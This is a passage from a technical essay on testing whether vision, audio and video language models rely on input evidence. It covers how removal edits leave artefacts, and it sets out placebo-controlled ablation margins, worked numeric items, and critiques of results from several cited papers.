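*Escape the Language Prior* (2026) has a milder form of the problem. It removes the stretches of audio that received the most attention, meaning the most weight in the model's internal calculations, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random stretches of equal length. Attention and accuracy are different quantities, so removing the high-attention stretches won't necessarily cause the larger loss. If it does, that shows only that those stretches mattered to the answer, and they may not contain what the question is about.

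### What each edit leaves behind

Blacking out part of an image removes every detail inside the region but creates a sharp edge, as *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) notes. If the black area follows an object's outline, it also leaves a silhouette. A glove-shaped black area at the end of a baseball player's arm is still good evidence of a glove. A rectangular box hides the outline but also covers some of the surroundings, and its size still hints at the object's size.

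Replacing video frames with black ones preserves the timing. Cutting the frames out makes everything after them happen earlier, which changes the correct answer to many questions about when something happens. But black frames can also make a model less likely to answer. When Jin and colleagues made every frame black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned an interval for only 12% of the questions. If a large part of a video is black, some of the lost support may therefore come from the model declining to answer more often.

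Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This avoids the hard edge but keeps coarse structure, so a blurred dog is still a dog-sized patch of roughly the right colour.

Object-removal software fills the gap with a plausible background but may leave the object's shadow or reflection. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three such tools on driving scenes, using ratings from five people. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, which the paper attributes to its removal of shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still reviewed the object outlines by hand and checked the finished frames for traces.

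The software is also biased in what it paints. To address this, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) regenerated all its edited images with a very different tool, and its main finding held.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a more direct check, asking the image editor to reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. It then measured how far Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Removing an object moved them by 0.138 on average when the model reasoned before answering, and by 0.096 in the other prompt format. The copies with nothing removed moved them by about 0.079 and 0.035, which is 0.060 and 0.061 less. The paper is right that artefacts alone don't explain the effect, but re-rendering the picture produced more than half of the shift in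 the first case and over a third in the second. Some of the 0.079 may instead be random variation in the model's reasoning.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can edit its visual tokens instead of the picture. *Evidence-RL* replaces the tokens that cover a region with the mean of neighbouring tokens. This avoids leaving a blank region, but the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture. Tokens outside the region may therefore carry traces of the object, and the mean can reintroduce some of them. Audio tokens can overlap in a similar way, which is why *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) silences short stretches of the raw waveform before the encoder processes it.

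Editing tokens can also destroy far more than the target. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) tested removing the component along one direction in the model's representation space from the tokens that cover an object. With one choice of direction, this removed the object from the model's caption in 86.0% of cases but preserved only 14.1% of the rest of the caption, damage that a check for the object alone would have missed.

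For a natural recording, the usual edit is to turn down a stretch of sound. Khalooei and Sabokrou reduced the chosen window by 40 or 100 decibels, with a 50-millisecond fade at each edge. In one clip, this lowered the probability that the model would report laughter from 0.905 to 0.133. A 40-decibel reduction leaves 1% of the amplitude, which is nearly inaudible next to the rest of the clip. But audio encoders commonly work with the logarithm of the energy, so the sound may still be present in the model's input. Turning down a window also reduces every other sound in it. For example, an edit that removes a dog's bark also removes the jingle of its collar during the bark.

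In a mixture built from separate recordings, researchers can delete the bark and keep the jingle, but this makes the mixture quieter. To check whether models were reacting to the lower volume, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each edited mixture rescaled to the original loudness. The share of defective answers rose by 2.9 points as the competing sounds got louder, compared with 3.5 points without rescaling, so the lower volume explains little of the effect. However, rescaling also makes the remaining sounds louder than they were in the original mixture.

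### Lost evidence or a damaged input

All these edits can produce inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) is the classic statement of this problem for image classifiers. To test whether a method had correctly identified the important pixels, researchers were removing those pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues objected that accuracy might fall because the classifier had lost information, or because it had never been trained on images with pieces missing.

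Their solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the supposedly important pixels with an uninformative value in both the training and test images, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence of lost information. Several popular methods were no better than random choice at finding important pixels.

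ROAR is poorly suited to testing whether a particular answer used the evidence. Retraining a large model for every kind of removal would take a lot of compute and would produce a different model. That model might learn to recognise dogs by their collars, which would show that collars are informative, but not whether the original model had relied on the bark. Tests of a fixed model instead use a placebo removal, which takes out an equal amount of the same input, by the same method, from outside the evidence segment. If both removals damage the input equally, the difference between their effects comes from what they removed.

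The amounts removed have to match because larger edits do more damage. Khalooei and Sabokrou criticised silent recordings as malformed inputs, but found that silencing the whole clip separated true claims from invented ones better than removing the window CLAP chose. They then fitted a straight line to the effect of silencing random windows of different lengths. For a fully silent clip, the line predicted that the probability of "yes" would fall by an average of 0.067 in Qwen2-Audio-7B and 0.710 in Audio Flamingo 3. The actual falls were 0.071 and 0.734, so duration alone would predict nearly all of the average effect of silence. When the windows were the same length, removing CLAP's choice had more effect than removing a random one in both models.

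Three papers compare removal methods on the same task. *Evidence-RL* measured how well each method distinguishes evidence regions from other regions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing tokens with the mean of their neighbours scored 0.669, with zeros 0.641, and with random noise 0.629.

The paper explains the order by writing a token as *b* + *e*, where *b* is what the context would lead one to expect and *e* is the evidence. An ideal removal would take away *e* and keep *b*. If *J* is the rate at which the answer's score changes with the token, the three edits change the score by approximately

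- neighbours' mean: *J*(*δ* − *e*)
- zeros: −*J*(*b* + *e*)
- noise: *J*(*ξ* − *e*)

Here *δ* is the difference between the neighbours' mean and *b*, and *ξ* is the noise. All three formulas contain −*Je*, the effect of losing the evidence. The mean adds only a small error if the neighbours resemble the expected background, whereas zeros also remove the background. The formula for noise assumes that *b* remains, but in the procedure the paper describes, noise replaces the whole token. The change is then *J*(*ξ* − *b* − *e*), which includes errors from both the added noise and the lost background and would help explain why noise came last.

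However, the differences are small, and each figure averages two versions of the test. Noise scored slightly better than zeros in one version. A method could also score well for reasons other than doing little damage.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared ways of removing the whole image. Their method, SAFE, reduces invented details by penalising words whose probability hardly rises when the model has the image. With LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, they obtained these scores on a benchmark of such errors, where higher is better:

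| What replaced the visual features | Score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A learned "no image" vector | 3.48 |
| The same features in shuffled order | 3.22 |
| Random noise | 3.15 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the effect of zeros isn't just a reaction to a strange input, because zeros and the learned vector perform alike. This evidence is reasonable but weak. The comparison used only a subset of a 96-item benchmark. In addition, the score measures how much the contrast helps reduce errors, and it could help even if part of it came from damage caused by the strange input.

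*Staying VIGILant* (2026) leaves the image intact and blocks the connections that carry information from the visual tokens to the text positions. On the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, its method scored 86.9% with blocked connections, 85.9% with shuffled images, 85.6% with blurred images and 84.7% with black images.

No removal method is best in every case, and none of the three papers measures damage directly. Black pixels ranked last in *Staying VIGILant*, while zeroed features ranked first for Zhao and colleagues, although these are different edits. The comparisons show that the choice of method can change the result, so the evidence removal and the placebo removal should always use the same one. A finding that holds under two very different methods deserves more trust than one tested with a single edit.

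### *Seeing without Looking*

Lan and colleagues tested seven open vision models, mainly on 300 POPE questions, about half of which have the answer "yes". They first found that discarding a random three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. The encoder may already have spread each object's information across many tokens, so they then edited the pictures themselves.

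Lan and colleagues' global edits change the picture without regard to the question. Accuracy was 94% to 98% with the original pictures, 85% to 89% with the top half black, and 76% to 81% with three quarters black. Mixing the picture with random noise, at three parts noise to one part picture, lowered accuracy to between 54% and 75%. They conclude that accuracy is insensitive to severe degradation. The black edits are weak evidence for this, because they leave any object in the uncovered part of the picture visible.

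Accuracy fell to between 50% and 57% in the paper's "no image" condition, which the supplement to *Seeing without Looking* describes as a fully black picture. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", six of the seven models answered "yes" to almost none of the questions about black pictures. "No" is the correct answer for a black picture, as it is for a silent recording, so the score of about 50% is weak evidence about the text prior.

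In the same version, some models answered "unknown" far more often when the picture was noisy than when it was partly blacked out. Gemma-3-12B gave that answer to 78% of questions when noise made up three quarters of the picture, but to only 9% when three quarters of it was black. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 81% and 5%. The other five models rarely answered "unknown" under either edit, except Molmo-7B, which did so for 16% of the noisy pictures.

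The entity-level edits affect only the object in the question. GPT-5 extracted the object's name, a detector called Grounding DINO put a box around it, and a third program, SAM2, traced its outline. Lan and colleagues then blacked out the outlined pixels (mask), blacked out the whole box (box), or had Gemini replace the object with an unrelated one (swap). They used only questions whose original answer was "yes", and counted how often the models still said "yes":

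| Model | Original (%) | Mask (%) | Box (%) | Swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not reported |

The mask left most answers unchanged. Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene is enough to support those answers. This is plausible, but the mask also leaves the object's exact silhouette. The box has a larger effect, but it removes both the silhouette and some of the scene, so we can't tell which of the two had supported the answer.

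The swap is a harder test because it provides visible evidence for answering "no". Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to 84% of the questions with the box and 34% with the swap. Every model tested still reported the missing object in at least 27% of cases. The effects also vary by benchmark. On MME, which covers a wider range of visual questions, the box reduced the rate from 74–85% to 20–45%.

Counting answers hides much of the change. For one model, which the supplement doesn't name, Lan and colleagues also report the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The odds below follow from the mean difference:

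| Picture supplied | Mean difference (nats) | Odds for "yes" | Items that fell by more than 1 nat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 | – |
| Mask | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 62 |
| Box | 1.14 | 3.1 to 1 | 67 |
| Swap | 1.05 | 2.8 to 1 | 68 |
| Fully black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 | 89 |

The mask lowered support for "yes" on 86% of the items and cut the odds implied by the mean to about a tenth of their original level. Those odds still favoured "yes" by nine to one, so support can weaken a great deal without changing the answer.

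Lan and colleagues report no placebo removal, so blacking out an equal area elsewhere might also have caused part of the 2.36-nat loss they measured with the mask. The percentages in the supplement correspond to 149 items, but only 117 passed the checks for a clean swap, so the swap figures may include some flawed pictures.

The paper offers two further reasons to think these models represent individual objects weakly. First, when asked to list what was in the picture, the models gave the object's name a median rank of 85 among possible first tokens, and 458 after the swap. These ranks are hard to interpret because a reply can begin with many other words. Second, tokens from different parts of a picture become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers. Lan and colleagues present this similarity as a possible explanation but don't test whether it causes the behaviour.

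### Choosing a method for images, audio and video

For images, boxes from people or a detector are a good starting point, but each one needs a visual check for second copies of the object. If the model's internals are accessible, replacing visual tokens with the mean of their neighbours is a good default. Otherwise, object-removal software can be used, and the same software should also be run on the picture without removing anything. A black box is acceptable for a quick test if the placebo is also a black box of the same size. An outline mask is best kept for testing whether the silhouette matters.

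For audio, mixtures of separate recordings are the cleanest option and the only one here that works for continuous or overlapping sounds. In natural recordings, a person should confirm the times that CLAP suggests. The edit should lower the sound by much more than 40 decibels and fade the edges, and it should be made to the waveform before the encoder receives it.

For video, the evidence segment includes every passage that shows the evidence, even repeats that the original annotators skipped. Removing it means blacking out those frames or replacing them with others from the same video, keeping the total length unchanged. If the evidence appears throughout, as when the question is whether a man is walking and he never stops, removing one passage cannot show whether the answer depended on the evidence.

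## Calculating the ablation margin

After the evidence segment and the edit are chosen, calculating the margin requires the model's probability of one fixed answer under four versions of the input. For the park recording, the answer is "yes", and the versions are the full recording, the recording without the bark, the recording without an equally long stretch from elsewhere in it, and no recording.

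### The formulas

Jin and colleagues set out the central subtraction in what they call a fixed-answer audit. Let ℓ(x) be the log-probability of the fixed answer when the model receives the question and the input x. Let x_E be the input without the evidence segment and x_O the input after a placebo removal. Then:

- evidence drop: d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)
- placebo drop: d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)
- total drop: d_T = ℓ(x) − ℓ(no input)
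- ablation margin: ψ = d_E − d_O

Each drop is the support, in nats, that the answer loses under one removal. The margin is the drop from removing the evidence minus the drop from removing an equal amount of something else. If every removal causes the same drop, the margin is zero, however large that drop is.

The original run appears in both drops and cancels, so ψ equals ℓ(x_O) − ℓ(x_E). A margin of 0.69 nats therefore means the answer is twice as probable after the placebo removal as after the evidence removal. The original run is still needed because two small drops can give the same margin as two large ones.

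To get these numbers, Jin and colleagues feed the model the question followed by the fixed answer and record the probability it assigns to each answer token. They choose the placebo frames at random from outside the event and average the placebo drop over three draws, since a single draw might include something important. They select these frames only by position, so a draw can still include another event in the same video.

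Their formula doesn't include the total drop, but *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), a paper on deciding when a vision model should decline to answer, calculates it with a black image as the missing input. The paper calls a claim grounded if its probability depends on the image at all, a looser standard than dependence on the evidence segment, and acknowledges that this score can't locate the evidence. For claims about left and right, it mirrors the image instead of masking part of it, which makes a correct claim false. Mirroring is a sensible way to test a spatial relation, but it has no obvious placebo.

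### Two worked items

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, each with probability 0.80. Both items are invented, and each answer is a single token.

| Version of the input | Item A: probability | Item A: drop (nats) | Item B: probability | Item B: drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Evidence removed | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Placebo removed | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
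| No input | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| **Ablation margin** | | **0.63** | | **−0.01** |

Item A's evidence drop is log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69. Subtracting the placebo drop of 0.06 leaves a margin of 0.63, so the answer is about 1.9 times as probable when the placebo segment is removed as when the evidence is removed.

None of the removals changes the probability of item B's answer much. The text prior alone gives the answer a probability of 0.72, and removing the evidence lowers the answer's probability slightly less than removing something irrelevant does. A benchmark would give the model one point for each item, and the model assigns both answers the same probability when nothing is removed.

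Real margins can look much smaller when researchers report them per token. On 112 video questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly, Jin and colleagues measured an evidence drop of 0.12 nats per token and a placebo drop of −0.06, for a margin of 0.18. The model's answers are about 18 tokens long, so the margin for a whole answer is roughly 3.2 nats, or a factor of about 25 in probability. This is far larger than item A's margin of 0.63.

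The placebo drop is negative, meaning that blacking out other frames made the correct answer slightly more probable, perhaps because fewer frames were left to compete with the event. This increase accounts for a third of the margin. When Jin and colleagues replaced frames with ones from another video instead of black ones, the evidence drop on the same questions was 0.06 and the placebo drop was −0.04, so the margin shrank to 0.10. A margin is hard to interpret without knowing both drops and how the frames were edited.

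Two of their other checks make the subtraction more convincing. In an earlier setup, they replaced each evidence frame with its neighbour half a sampling step away and did the same to the placebo frames. The two drops differed by only 0.004 nats per token, so editing inside the event does not create a margin by itself when the replacement shows nearly the same thing. They also tried the method on questions about slide decks, masking pages instead of frames. Masking the evidence pages produced drops of 2.00 nats per token for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while masking the same number of other pages produced drops of 0.00 and 0.06.

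### Reading the margin and the total drop together

The margin shows whether the evidence segment affects the model's answer more than the rest of the input does, while the total drop shows whether the input affects the answer at all.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total drop and margin both large | The answer depends on the input, and on the evidence segment in particular | Item A |
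| Total drop large, margin near zero | The answer depends on the input, but no more on the evidence segment than on an equal amount of the rest | A "yes" based on the general sound of a park |
| Both near zero | The text prior is enough to support the answer | Item B |
| Evidence drop larger than total drop | The edited input counts against the answer, while a missing input leaves the text prior in place | The laughter clip described below |

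What counts as "large" depends partly on sampling error, so there is no universal cut-off. A second bark elsewhere in the recording would also produce the second pattern.

The last pattern may be real, although it looks like a mistake because removing part of a recording seems to do more harm than removing all of it. Khalooei and Sabokrou report results that suggest an example. In their laughter clip, Qwen2-Audio-7B's fall from 0.905 to 0.133 is an evidence drop of 1.92 nats. Silencing a random window of the same length did not change the answer. When they asked this model about sounds without supplying any audio, its probability of "yes" averaged 0.935. If the laughter question was typical, its total drop was about −0.03 nats.

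These numbers are consistent because a clip with no laughter is evidence that the answer is "no", whereas a missing clip isn't evidence of anything, and this model defaults to "yes". Someone who ran only the no-input test would have concluded that the answer didn't depend on the recording.

Margins can also be clearly negative. If the footsteps were the placebo in the creaking-door example, the margin would be 0.75 − 2.75 = −2.0. A distinct sound is a poor placebo, but the negative sign correctly shows that the footsteps supported the answer more than the creak did.

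### Log-probability or the gap to a wrong answer

The same subtraction works on other measures of support. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply it to medical images. They measure support as the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer. They calculate how much this gap shrinks when they mask the region the question is about, then subtract how much it shrinks when they mask a random region of equal area. They score the original correct answer even if the masked image no longer supports it.

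With only two possible answers, this gap is the log odds. On this scale, item A's margin would be 1.50 instead of 0.63, and item B's would be −0.05. Both scales are valid, but margins on one are not comparable with margins on the other.

The gap is more sensitive than the log-probability when a model is very confident. Suppose that removing the evidence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.90. The log-probability falls by only 0.10 nats, because it was already close to its maximum of zero. The odds fall from 99:1 to 9:1, so the gap shrinks by 2.40 nats. Many correct answers to easy questions are this confident, so log-probabilities can make real dependence look negligible.

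On the other hand, the gap can stay the same when the model shifts towards declining to answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and that of "no" from 0.20 to 0.10, because the model now gives "I can't tell" a probability of 0.50. The log-probability of "yes" falls by 0.69 nats, but the odds of "yes" against "no" are still 4 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, the gap is usually the better choice, with the probability of declining reported beside it. Open-ended answers have no fixed list of wrong alternatives, so the log-probability is more practical.

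A report should also state which answer is held fixed. Jin and colleagues score the interval that annotators marked, and *Evidence-RL* scores the answer the model gave. The two answers are the same for a correct "yes", but two correct intervals can differ by several seconds. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right, the annotated interval's log-probability averaged about −1.35 nats per token, a probability of roughly 0.26. The model had often found the event but would have given slightly different times.

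### Dividing by the spread of the placebo drops

A margin of 0.14 nats is impressive if placebo removals hardly ever change the answer's support, and unimpressive if they change it by 0.20 either way. *Evidence-RL* therefore compares the evidence drop with both the average and the spread of several placebo drops:

standardised margin = tanh[(d_E − mean of d_O) / (standard deviation of d_O + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The paper uses three placebo regions per picture, each with the same area as the evidence region and almost no overlap with it. Together they estimate how much the answer's support changes when something irrelevant is removed, so they are not individually paired with the evidence region.

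The effect is easiest to see on the worked items. Suppose the placebo removals leave the answer with probabilities of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 in one case, and 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in another. Item C is a new invented item that also starts at 0.80. Ignoring ε, the results are:

| Item | Probability without evidence | Plain margin (nats) | Standardised, similar placebos | Standardised, varied placebos |
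|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.76 | −0.01 | −0.76 | −0.13 |

(The plain margins are for the similar placebos. The varied ones lower them by about 0.01.)

The standardised version rightly discounts item C's margin when the placebo results vary. But with similar placebos, it gives items A and C the same score, even though A's plain margin is more than four times as large. It also turns item B's trivial −0.01 into −0.76 because three placebo removals happened to give similar results, and three values give a very unreliable estimate of spread.

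The plain and standardised margins can move in opposite directions. When *Evidence-RL* enlarged the evidence boxes to 1.5 times their size on 41 counting questions, the average plain margin rose from 1.85 to 2.00 while the average standardised margin fell from 0.386 to 0.295.

The plain margin is better for reporting how much an answer depends on its evidence, and for comparing models, because a nat means the same thing for every item. The standardised margin suits cases where placebo drops vary greatly between items, or where a few extreme items would dominate an average. *Evidence-RL* gives an example of such an average. On 500 counting questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's average drop was 2.57 nats when the evidence region was neutralised and 0.64 when other regions were, yet the evidence region had the larger drop on only 63.4% of the questions. A bounded score is also convenient as a training reward,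 which is how the paper uses it. For measurement, a dozen or more placebo removals per item would make the estimate of the spread much more reliable.

### Why ratios are unstable

Dividing the evidence drop by the total drop to estimate how much of the model's reliance on the input is reliance on the evidence can mislead when the total drop is small. For item A, the ratio is 0.69/0.83, or 0.84, which seems reasonable. For item B, it is 0.05/0.11, or 0.49, which would mean that about half of the model's reliance on the input is reliance on the evidence. But the model hardly relies on the input for item B, and the same calculation attributes 61% of that reliance to the placebo segment.

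The ratio gives absurd results when the total drop is close to zero. If item B's probability with no input were 0.79 instead of 0.72, the ratio would be about 4.1. At 0.81, it would be about −4.1, so a change of two percentage points in a quantity that barely matters would reverse the conclusion.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied this idea to text in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They measured how far a text classifier's confidence fell when they removed the words that people had marked as important, divided this by the fall with all the words removed, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. They divided by the total fall because models differ in what they predict from an empty input. On one fact-checking dataset, the marked words had seemed to matter more for "refutes" than for "supports", and the division largely removed this difference.

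However, one of their datasets also shows where the division fails. A classifier trained to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicts "no attack" when it receives no input. For comments without an attack, the total fall, which is the divisor, is therefore close to zero. Limiting the result to between 0 and 1 would only hide the problem, because item B's 4.1 would become a perfect score of 1.

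Dividing by the placebo drop is worse, because that drop should be close to zero. With the averages Jin and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ratio would be 0.12/−0.06, or −2, even though the model's answers do depend on the evidence.

They use a safer index alongside the margin:

c = (d_E − d_O) / (|d_E| + |d_O| + 0.05)

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored, so the two drops can't cancel, and the 0.05 keeps the denominator above zero. Item A scores 0.78 and item B scores −0.08. The index helps check whether a difference between models is just a difference in the scale of their log-probabilities. It can't replace the margin, because an item with drops of 0.12 and −0.06 also scores 0.78 but has a margin of only 0.18.

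Ratios are much more reliable when the numerator and denominator are each averaged over many questions. Jin and colleagues calculate an "evidence share" from newly generated answers to 1,000 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 17.0% of them correctly with the evidence frames blacked out and 54.3% with the same number of other frames blacked out, so removing the evidence reduced its correct answers by 1 − 17.0/54.3, or 69%. The denominator is far from zero, and no single question can change the ratio much. An average of 1,000 separate ratios would lack this protection.

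### Does location matter, or only the amount removed?

*Does Location Matter?*, by Khalooei and Sabokrou, is the most direct comparison of local removal with blank and absent audio. They asked three open models whether named sounds were present in recordings, and measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no". In the main test, on Qwen2-Audio-7B, replacing the recording with a blank one changed 10.8% of the correct "yes" answers to "no". Silencing a short window that CLAP chose changed only 1.0%.

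The blank removes the whole clip, typically ten seconds, while the local edit removes two to four. This difference could explain the result even if the location of a sound matters to the model. Khalooei and Sabokrou fitted a straight line to random removals, and it predicted nearly all of the blank's average effect. They conclude that the blank's advantage is largely an artefact of how much it removes.

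The conclusion is sound as a warning against comparing edits of different sizes, but the line is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation for Qwen2-Audio is 0.21, so length accounts for only about 4% of the variation between individual results. For Audio Flamingo 3, the correlation is 0.73 and length accounts for 53%. The line also extrapolates from windows covering roughly 20% to 40% of a clip to a removal of 100%. Length is not a pure measure of damage either, because a longer removal is more likely to remove the evidence. A random four-second window covers a brief sound in a ten-second clip about 40% of the time, while a blank always covers it.

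Comparing windows of equal length avoids most of these problems. With four-second windows and the stronger silencing, removing the window CLAP chose lowered Qwen2-Audio's probability of "yes" by 0.041 on average, and removing a random window lowered it by 0.016. For Audio Flamingo 3, the drops were 0.393 and 0.233. The margins, in probability instead of nats, are 0.025 and 0.160. So the window's location matters in both models, though only slightly in Qwen2-Audio.

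These margins are probably too small because the averages seem to include every "yes" answer, even false ones, for which there was no sound to remove. False answers made up 43% of Qwen2-Audio's "yes" answers and 7% of Audio Flamingo 3's, which may explain part of the difference between their margins.

The random windows are also not true placebos, because nothing in the described procedure keeps them from overlapping the window CLAP chose. Two four-second windows placed at random in a ten-second clip overlap 89% of the time, so many of the random removals took out some of the same audio. The effect of location shrank sharply when Khalooei and Sabokrou repeated the test on a benchmark whose clips had a median length of 3.8 seconds. This is expected, since any pair of two-second windows in a clip of that length must overlap. Choosing the placebo only from outside the evidence segment prevents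 overlap, but it requires the segment to fill no more than half of the input.

Removing more of a picture does not always have a larger effect. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions, masking either the evidence box or a control region of equal area. The model answered 37.0% of the questions correctly with the evidence masked and 59.2% with the control region masked, the latter only 1.1 points below its accuracy on the original pictures. The gap between the two conditions was 27.6 points when the box covered less than 0.21% of the picture and 13.7 points when it covered more than 2.4%. The small boxes probably came mostly from questions about one tiny object, for which nothing else in the picture helps. The equal-area control is needed to show that what an edit removes can matter more than how much it removes.

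### When the location is known

Qwen2-Audio's small margin could mean that the model doesn't depend on any particular part of a recording, or that CLAP often chose the wrong part. To separate these explanations, Khalooei and Sabokrou inserted a real sound at a known time into recordings that lacked it. They kept the 608 mixtures for which Qwen2-Audio answered "yes", and silenced windows of equal length in each one:

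| Window silenced | Answers that changed to "no" (%) | Average fall in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sound really was | 16.8 | 0.126 |
| Where CLAP placed it | 10.5 | 0.079 |
| Random | 3.1 | 0.016 |

Both explanations are partly right. The margin in changed answers is 13.7 points at the true location and 7.4 at the one CLAP chose, so CLAP's errors reduced the measured margin by nearly half. When an automatically chosen segment gives a small margin, it is worth checking the segment before concluding that the model made little use of its input.

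Even so, 83% of the answers survived the removal of the inserted sound. Khalooei and Sabokrou interpret this as real, partial insensitivity to location, and contrast it with a "near-total" effect of blanking. That contrast doesn't fit Qwen2-Audio, for which blanking changed only 10.8% of answers on the natural recordings. A simpler explanation for many of the surviving answers is the model's strong tendency to say "yes", which was its answer to 87% of the questions in the main test. The procedure required a "yes" to the mixture but apparently not a "no" before the sound was inserted, so for some mixtures the model may have said "yes" with or without the sound.

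### Audio Flamingo 3's opposite pattern

The paper also reports how often local and random removals changed correct "yes" answers in all three models, at a weaker and a stronger setting:

| Model | Weaker: CLAP's window (%) | Weaker: random (%) | Stronger: CLAP's window (%) | Stronger: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
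| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 62.5 | 41.5 |

Audio Flamingo 3 behaves very differently from the other two. It answered "yes" to only 11% of the questions, and 93% of those answers were correct. Without audio, its probability of "yes" is close to zero, and a blank recording changed all its correct "yes" answers to "no". Its total drop is therefore large on nearly every item, so the drop can't show which answers depended on the right sound.

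Khalooei and Sabokrou suggest that the pattern follows the family of audio encoder more than the size of the model, since the two Qwen models resemble each other. They note that with three models this is only a hypothesis. The models' different default answers may matter as much, because a model that tends to answer "yes" still does so when the sound is removed, while one that tends to answer "no" returns to "no" once enough of the recording is removed.

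Audio Flamingo 3 has by far the largest margin in percentage points, 21.0 at the stronger setting compared with 3.5 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its answers are also by far the most easily disturbed. Silencing CLAP's window changes 62.5% of them, but silencing a random window changes 41.5%, so someone who ran only the first test might wrongly attribute the whole 62.5% to the missing sound.

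## From single margins to a verdict on a model

Judging a model requires margins from hundreds of questions, and how evaluators select and score them can make support appear to fall even where the model did not use the evidence.

### Scoring one answer or asking for a new one

After an edit, a tester can measure the probability the model now gives its original answer (fixed-answer scoring) or have the model answer again. Suppose a model first places an event at 13 to 23 seconds, then at 10 to 16 seconds after the edit. Jin and colleagues point out that the model could have lost its evidence or just made a different guess. Fixed-answer scoring avoids this ambiguity because it scores the same interval every time.

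However, it requires log-probabilities for an answer that the tester supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. It can also skip the model's written reasoning, as when Jin and colleagues test TimeZero and Time-R1, two models that normally reason before answering. Inserting the original reasoning would not help, because it might contain the words "a dog barks at four seconds", and the model could then copy its answer from that text even after the bark was removed from the audio.

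Jin and colleagues therefore had both models answer 1,000 questions again, this time with their reasoning. The evidence share, the proportion of correct answers lost because the evidence was missing, was 1.3 points higher than the base model's for TimeZero and 4.4 points lower for Time-R1. The 95% intervals for both differences included zero, which agrees with the fixed-answer results.

The two methods can also give conflicting results. In one of Jin and colleagues' answer formats, the model writes the interval between two tags, and the first token after the opening tag determines whether it gives a time or declines. One model they trained had a margin 1.62 nats per token higher than its base model's, but nearly all of the increase came from the tags and that first token. In a format where the model chooses only the times, the increase shrank to 0.10. Yet when the model generated new answers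 in that format, masking the event still lowered its accuracy by 15 points more than masking other frames did, relative to the base model.

For a model that answers directly, fixed-answer scoring is the better main measure, with some generated answers as a check. For a model that reasons at length, generated answers should be the main measure, because they include the reasoning that users get.

### Models that give no log-probabilities

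A tester who can't get log-probabilities can ask the same question many times with some randomness in the output and count how often each answer appears. If "yes" comes up in 16 of 20 replies, its estimated probability is 0.80. The margin is the share of "yes" after placebo removal minus the share after evidence removal. Shares are safer than nats here because an answer that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

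The number of replies needed depends on the size of the margin. For item A in the worked examples, "yes" had a probability of 0.75 after the placebo removal and 0.40 after the evidence removal, and 20 replies per version will usually reveal the difference. For item C, where the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65, it takes about 160 replies per version to make the margin of error as small as the difference. A verdict on the model doesn't need that precision for every item. For a fixed number of calls, asking more questions estimates the average margin more precisely than repeating the same ones.

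When a model gives one reply per version of the input, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that change. Answers also change when the input stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice testing, found that reordering the options changed closed models' answers about as often as repeating the question in the same order. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering. The placebo flip rate already includes this variation, because a placebo removal is also a rerun. Comparing it with the flip rate from rerunning the original input shows how much of it comes from the edit.

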